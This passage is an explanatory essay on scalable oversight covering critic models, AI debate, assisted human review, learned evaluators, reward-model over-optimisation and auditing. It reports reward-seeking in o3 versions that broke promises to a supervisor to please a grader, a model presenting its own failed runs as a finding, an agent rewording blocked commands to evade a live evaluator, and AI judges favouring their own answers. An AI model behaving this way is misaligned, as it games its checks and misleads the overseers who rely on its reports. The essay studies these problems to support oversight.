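OpenAI later trained a critic for computer programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, called it CriticGPT and trained it in three steps:

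1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug and writes down what is wrong.
2. Language models write several critiques of the program, and the contractor ranks them.
3. The researchers use these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

The planted bug makes critiques easier to rank because contractors know where it is and can quickly see whether a critique mentions it. They agreed with each other less often about critiques of programs without a planted bug, and critics trained only on those programs did much worse.

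CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did. The experiment measured the quality of a slow review, so it does not show whether the help saves any of the 50 minutes.

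In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second evaluator agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second evaluators rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the critic having selected the answers in the first group, though that selection is itself useful when evaluators have little time to recheck answers.

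McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques under a time limit. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, and they could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. The team suspected that the critic had too little computing power, because they had sampled many attempts to get a program that solved each problem but only one critique of each program. If they are right, the amount of help evaluators need depends on how much computation went into the work they are judging.

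### Two systems arguing before a judge

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and respond to each other's arguments for a set number of rounds. A judge then picks the more convincing answer. If developers use debate for training, the winner receives the reward, so each side benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

Debate should save the judge from having to search for evidence. In a debate about deleting "export_tmp", one side might call the folder temporary, and the other might quote a log entry showing that a customer uploaded a contract there yesterday. The judge then only has to check the log entry. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. It can fail if the judge doesn't have time to follow the refutation, or if a false argument sounds better than the true one.

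The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser does no better than chance.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve their accuracy, so judges who are short of time can skip that step. The judges' confidence was also a guide to their accuracy. In one version, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organisation could accept such verdicts and spend its remaining time on the less confident ones.

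The judges in that study could not read the story that the questions were about, but the debaters could. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate can help in this arrangement by revealing hidden evidence, and that consultancy looks artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Hiding the story is still somewhat realistic, because someone with three minutes cannot read all of it either.

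More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after advice from a single AI system.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

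Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it. Among people who read debates, combining answers by vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving confident voters more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not help further, so voting separately is the better choice for judges who are short of time.

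The experiments compared accuracy but not speed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate could be 600 words long and take about two and a half minutes to read. Voting multiplies that time by the number of voters. Carro and colleagues also mention earlier experiments by Parrish and others in which short debates did not improve people's accuracy on questions about QuALITY passages. Wen and colleagues cite the Parrish team's practice in support of their own three-minute limit.

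### Sixty seconds with a fallible critic

Suppose the file agent waits for approval before each deletion, and a reviewer has 60 seconds to decide. A full check takes 120 seconds, so the reviewer can look in only half the places where a problem might show up. Of 100 proposed deletions, 10 would destroy something people need. Working alone, the reviewer finds the problem in 5 of those 10.

A critic model now comments on the deletions. It identifies the real problem in 8 of the 10 harmful ones and makes no comment on the other 2. It also reports a nonexistent problem in 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Each comment is specific, such as "the billing program reads this folder", so the reviewer can check it in 20 seconds by opening that program's settings.

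A careful reviewer checks every comment and uses the remaining time to search. They confirm the 8 real problems the critic flagged and find 1 of the 2 it missed, so they catch 9 of the 10. They also reject all 18 invented problems. A trusting reviewer blocks every deletion the critic flags and approves the rest. They stop 8 harmful deletions but also block 18 harmless ones, so most of their blocks are mistakes.

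The critic might also share a blind spot with the agent and name only 2 of the 10 real problems. The number of harmful deletions that each reviewer stops is then quite different:

| Reviewer | Critic names 8 of 10 problems | Critic names 2 of 10 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | 5 | 5 |
| Trusts the critic | 8 | 2 |
| Checks comments and keeps searching | 9 | 6 |

The trusting reviewer needs only a few seconds per deletion and saves by far the most time. A company that measured only speed would therefore prefer this reviewer, who checks nothing. The careful reviewer saves time only on the 8 deletions where they confirm a problem in 20 seconds and can stop.

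This help depends on the critic's comments being quick to check. If the critic wrote only that "something may still need this folder", the reviewer would need the full 120 seconds to rule it out, and would have to guess if they had only 60.

### When people rely on the help too much

Real reviewers often behave more like the trusting one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, and people knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

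People answered 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have reached 75% by copying its answers. They took about seven minutes per question, so rushing does not explain the shortfall. In a second experiment, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Showing people arguments for both answers before the conversation made them less likely to adopt the model's answer. It did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. Those questions matter most in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The analysis of those questions was not planned in advance, so the result needs another test.

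Recchia and colleagues also summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. By that comparison, working together tended to make results worse when the task was making decisions and better when it was creating content. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

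Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard. The people in Recchia's first experiment did not meet it, although the model's help raised their accuracy by 16 points. The meta-analysis also found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023. When the purpose is to find out whether an AI system is reliable, accepting the system's own answers is not a real alternative, even if they are usually right.

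Still, the pattern is awkward for scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge systems that know more than they do. In the experiments, adding a person usually made results worse when the system knew more. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that its human-AI teams had probably done well partly because people knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve. An evaluator who knows the company's customers may keep it for longer than one who answers general questions about medicine.

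### False alarms and shared blind spots

Invented flaws have remained a problem since CriticGPT. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI tried adding AI-written reviews to the human ones, a real version of the research-reviewing helper that Leike and colleagues had imagined. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, but thought them more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. About half agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. These opinions don't show whether the reviews were right or saved anyone time.

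False alarms take up evaluators' time but need not cause wrong verdicts if people can check them. Developers can reduce false alarms by making a critic more cautious, but it will then miss more real flaws. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would give the best training data.

Missed flaws are harder to deal with, because the evaluator sees nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and to criticise them. A model that writes something false because it lacks a fact will probably lack that fact when it writes the critique too, but they argue that many errors are easier to recognise than to avoid. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries than smaller models did, even though the larger models' summaries were harder to fault. But a model could sometimes identify a poor answer without producing a critique that showed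 people why it was poor.

Planted bugs are a partial remedy. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to add bugs that the existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, so the training data covered some of the critic's weak points. However, the planted bugs differed from the mistakes that language models make on their own. A critic from a different developer might have different blind spots, but it would still miss the billing failure without information about the billing program.

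Training a policy on the assisted verdicts can also make a kind of error more common if the evaluators and their critic both miss it, just as training can with unaided evaluators. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better policies. They did not test this because training separate policies with and without critiques would have been too expensive. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

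### How much time the help saves

The clearest evidence that AI help saves time comes from legal paperwork. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, a court can give the other side a default judgment, but someone should first check that the filing meets the requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked filings with and without an AI assistant that cited passages in the documents. The assistant reduced review time by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement. Reviewers using it also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

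The reviewers were therefore both faster and more accurate, a combination that neither the critique nor the debate experiments had clearly shown. The task suited this kind of help because each requirement was a definite question whose answer was usually in the documents. But few of the filings had defects, and for some requirements the apparent change in how many defects people caught was a difference of only one or two cases. The study is better evidence that the help reduced false alarms than that it reduced missed defects, and missed defects matter more if one deletion in 10,000 is a disaster.

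AI systems can also save time by showing which cases people can skip. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on medical audits, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. An agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule decides which verdicts a clinician must review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For an organisation with too few reviewers, this difference matters much more than the 0.3-point difference in accuracy. The study counted the cases people had to review but did not measure how long each review took.

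Suppose both savings carried over to the file agent, so that people reviewed only 29.6% of its actions and spent 34% less time on each. Reviewing a day's actions would then take about 188 hours instead of 960, and 23 to 24 people instead of 120. That could make it practical to judge many more recorded actions for training.

But each review would still take 79 seconds, and the agent acts every three seconds. A single evaluator could keep up with it live only if the help cut the judgement time by 97.5%. Just reading a 20-word critique takes about five seconds, before the evaluator checks whether it is true.

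## Replacing the slow human judge with a fast learned one

Even with AI help, a person needs more than a minute to judge an action that the file agent takes in three seconds. A model can evaluate it in a fraction of a second. Developers can have people judge a sample of actions carefully, then train a model, called a learned evaluator, to predict how those people would have judged the rest.

Suppose people spend 100 hours judging 3,000 of the file agent's recorded actions, at 120 seconds each. If a model trained on those judgements takes a tenth of a second per action, it can judge a day's 28,800 actions in 48 minutes, compared with 960 hours for people. This speed is easy to get, but the quality of the model's verdicts depends on how soundly people judged the sample, how closely live situations resemble it, and whether the verdicts stay accurate once a policy is trained to score well on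 them.

### Reward models and written principles

The reward model in RLHF is already a learned evaluator. People made 900 comparisons to teach the simulated robot its backflip, and the reward model scored everything else. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it. Developers can test the reward model on its own and keep it when they replace the policy with a more capable one.

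A reward model learns its standard from examples, so changing the standard usually requires new comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the comparisons with written principles. A language model first answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

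OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) also teaches the policy the text of the safety rules, so it can reason about them before answering. During reinforcement learning, another model with access to the rules scores the answers. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode also applies written rules, but to live actions.

Rewriting a principle is much quicker than collecting thousands of new judgements. But a principle such as "do not delete files that anyone needs" does not specify which files people need. The evaluator still has to find out who uses "export_tmp", and people still have to check whether it applies the principle as they would.

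### Turning slow, assisted judgements into fast ones

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a fast model and combines the answers. This step, called amplification, is slow but should give better answers than the model alone. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, which is called distillation. People use the improved model to help with harder questions in the next round.

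For the file agent, the question might be whether it can safely delete a folder. The person could ask the model which programs read the folder, who last changed its contents and whether a separate backup exists. After distillation, the model answers the whole question in a tenth of a second. In the next round, a person judging the agent's plan for an hour can ask the model about every folder in it.

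Mistakes can build up over the rounds. Suppose the model answers 98% of simple questions correctly, and a combined answer is right only if all three of its parts are. If the errors are independent, 94% of the combined answers are right. If a new model copied these answers perfectly and supplied the three parts of each answer in the next round, only 83% of that round's combined answers would be right. People can prevent some of these mistakes by asking the same question in several ways, but only if the model's mistakes vary from one wording to the next.

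The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems, with a program instead of a person splitting up the questions. They are evidence that the training procedure can work, but they do not show that people can break real judgements into parts this way.

### What the sample has to get right

A learned evaluator is faster than the people whose judgements it was trained on, but it copies the mistakes they share. If they all wrongly approved moving the invoice templates, the model will approve it too.

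Random mistakes do less damage because they partly cancel out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after adding random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They generated the noise with the Bradley-Terry formula, so most reversals would have been between answers of similar quality. The reward models still improved with more data in much the same pattern as without noise.

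The sample also has to cover the kinds of input the evaluator will receive. A reward model scores any input, however strange. If all 3,000 judged deletions involved ordinary folders, it may score the deletion of a link just as confidently. The Blocker in the Atari experiments failed this way when the agent found an unfamiliar corner of the screen. Training the policy makes unfamiliar inputs more likely, because it changes the policy's behaviour and favours any unfamiliar action that the evaluator overrates.

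### Why a higher score can mean worse behaviour

Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges because human labels would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored those answers with the large one.

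In one method, best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the small reward model picks its favourite. As *n* grows, the chosen answers differ more from the language model's usual ones. The researchers measured this difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical behaviour and for best-of-*n* equals

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With *d* for the square root of *K*, the following formula fitted the true gain, meaning the improvement according to the large model:

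$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the small model's errors eat up the improvement. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True gain |
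|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The gain here is largest with about 147 answers. With 60,000, a third of that gain is lost, and by the formula none would remain at about 24 million. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so it does not show this loss.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*). A penalty for drifting from the original model worked much like stopping training early. It limited the decline but did not give a better result for the same amount of drift, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

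Some of the shortfall comes from noise, because picking the highest score favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate. If noise and true quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But this kind of noise would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

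Leaving out the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as direct preference optimization followed much the same curve when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences.

### How much further more judgements allow training to go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

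$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

While *K* is less than ln *M*, the policy can still improve by moving further from its starting point. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, moving further mostly exploits the reward model's errors, and only new judgements raise the limit on how much the policy can improve.

They raise it slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases ln *M* from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by 40%. At 120 seconds per comparison, people would have to work 10,000 hours instead of 20 for that 40%. (This treats every comparison as equally relevant to every prompt, and ignores constant factors.)

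The formula fitted well in tests over this range, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. But Aouad and colleagues chose among existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy. They name tests with human preferences and real policy training as the next step, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly returns grow than to how much training is safe for a particular agent.

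Collecting new judgements during training may help more than collecting a larger batch at the start. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total movement into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* ln *k* to the true gain. Ten rounds would add 2.3β*d*, and a hundred would add twice that. They did not test this estimate. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail for very short rounds.

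### Learning what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a reward model without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Tallinn and Ngo describe the general danger that a policy learns a goal that matches the reward for most of training but later diverges from it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. A model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task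 and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For a second copy, they swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership preferred. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
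| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points earlier in the run and 78 points late in it. The researchers also tested harmless programming style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

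These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not a model trained on human verdicts. The results are still a serious concern for learned evaluators, because a policy with this tendency will follow the evaluator wherever its verdicts differ from those of the people it stands in for.

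It may also be hard to train the tendency away. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising a bad action may only teach such a model more about what the grader rewards in that setting. Checking ordinary work will not reveal the problem, since the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Auditors would need to look at cases where they are likely to disagree with the grader.

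### How AI judges compare with careful people

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and others found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers, leaving out ties, while people agreed with one another on 81%. For this kind of preference, GPT-4 was already about as good a substitute for a human judge as another person was.

But high average agreement can hide the mistakes that matter. If one in 10,000 of the file agent's actions is a disastrous deletion, a program that approves everything agrees with a perfect evaluator 99.99% of the time.

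Models are also weaker judges of complicated work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, and held the results to the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An evaluator with the same weakness would probably accept such a report. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

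AI judges may also favour their own work. If developers used such a judge to score training, it could penalise better answers from which the policy should learn. Studies disagree about how common this self-preference is:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges of medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. For seven of the eight, the bias remained when the researchers removed the scoring guidelines. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.
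- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias.
- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent bias to uncertainty about which answer is right. The researchers corrected for this by comparison with models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

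The disagreement is partly about measurement, but it affects the remedy. If a judge favours its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem, a more capable judge should help. If it favours its own style, developers need to use a different model as the judge. Another model from the same family may not be different enough, because the medical judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, also found signs of favouritism within one model family.

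However, a judge closely related to the model it assesses may be better at recognising what that model is doing. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, cites evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but warns that a related judge may share the same blind spots. In Garg's tests, judges trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently, but favoured their own character or family only slightly.

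### Scoring training and vetting live actions

A learned evaluator used in training can spend minutes scoring each recorded action, just as a person can. Its speed affects the cost of training but not the safety of the files.

An evaluator that vets live actions has to decide before each action takes effect. If the program holds each of the file agent's commands for a tenth of a second, the agent becomes about 3% slower. A hold of 120 seconds would make it 41 times slower. The evaluator should also judge a bulk command as a whole before it starts, because checking 48,218 file deletions one by one, at a tenth of a second each, would take 80 minutes. To judge the whole command in advance, the evaluator has to find out where any links lead before approving it.

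A learned evaluator's random errors partly cancel out in training, but in live use, failing to catch a single deletion can be a disaster. One advantage of a live evaluator is that the policy hasn't been trained to get past it, as long as the developers keep its verdicts out of the reward.

Repeated attempts, a small-scale version of best-of-*n*, can weaken this protection. Suppose the evaluator misses a harmful command 10% of the time, independently for each new wording. An agent that rewords the command after each block has a 65% chance of getting it through within ten attempts. If the program calls a person after three blocks, that chance falls to 27%.

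Developers could use a slow evaluator to train the policy and a separate fast one, distilled from careful human verdicts, to check its actions live. If they use the same model for both, training will teach the policy to pass the live check, even where the check is wrong.

### How many verdicts people need to check

People can audit a learned evaluator by judging a random sample of its verdicts themselves. If the evaluator is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance that *n* audits include at least one error is

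$$1 - 0.99^n$$

| Audits | Chance of finding at least one error | Time at 120 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1.7 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 3.3 hours |
| 299 | 95% | 10 hours |
| 459 | 99% | 15 hours |

One person can do 299 audits in a little over one working day, which is enough to detect a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point either way takes about 1,500 audits, or 51 hours.

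To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 actions, auditors must check 29,956 actions, which takes about 1,000 hours. They need far fewer audits if they know which kinds of action cause the errors. If only one action in 100 is a deletion and all the disastrous errors are deletions, then one deletion in 100 is a disaster, and 299 audits of deletions are enough. They would still need to audit some other actions, or they would never find the moved invoice templates.

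These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they notice half, they need 598 audits instead of 299. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, they need about 2,200.

Auditors should also reach their own verdict before seeing the evaluator's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts were not necessarily wrong to agree, since such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But an auditor who agrees this readily provides little independent evidence of whether the evaluator is right.

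People can also focus on disputed cases. For example, two evaluators from different developers could judge every action, and a person could decide whenever they disagree. This finds errors more efficiently than random sampling but misses errors that both evaluators make, so some audits should still cover cases where they agree.

The labels also need updating whenever the policy or its surroundings change. If the company adds a program that reads "export_tmp" once a month, an old label marking the folder as safe to delete becomes wrong, and the evaluator will keep rating the deletion as safe until somebody supplies a new label. Auditors can add the errors they find to the training data, but they then need a new random sample to test the retrained evaluator, because it may have learned the corrected cases without improving on the rest.
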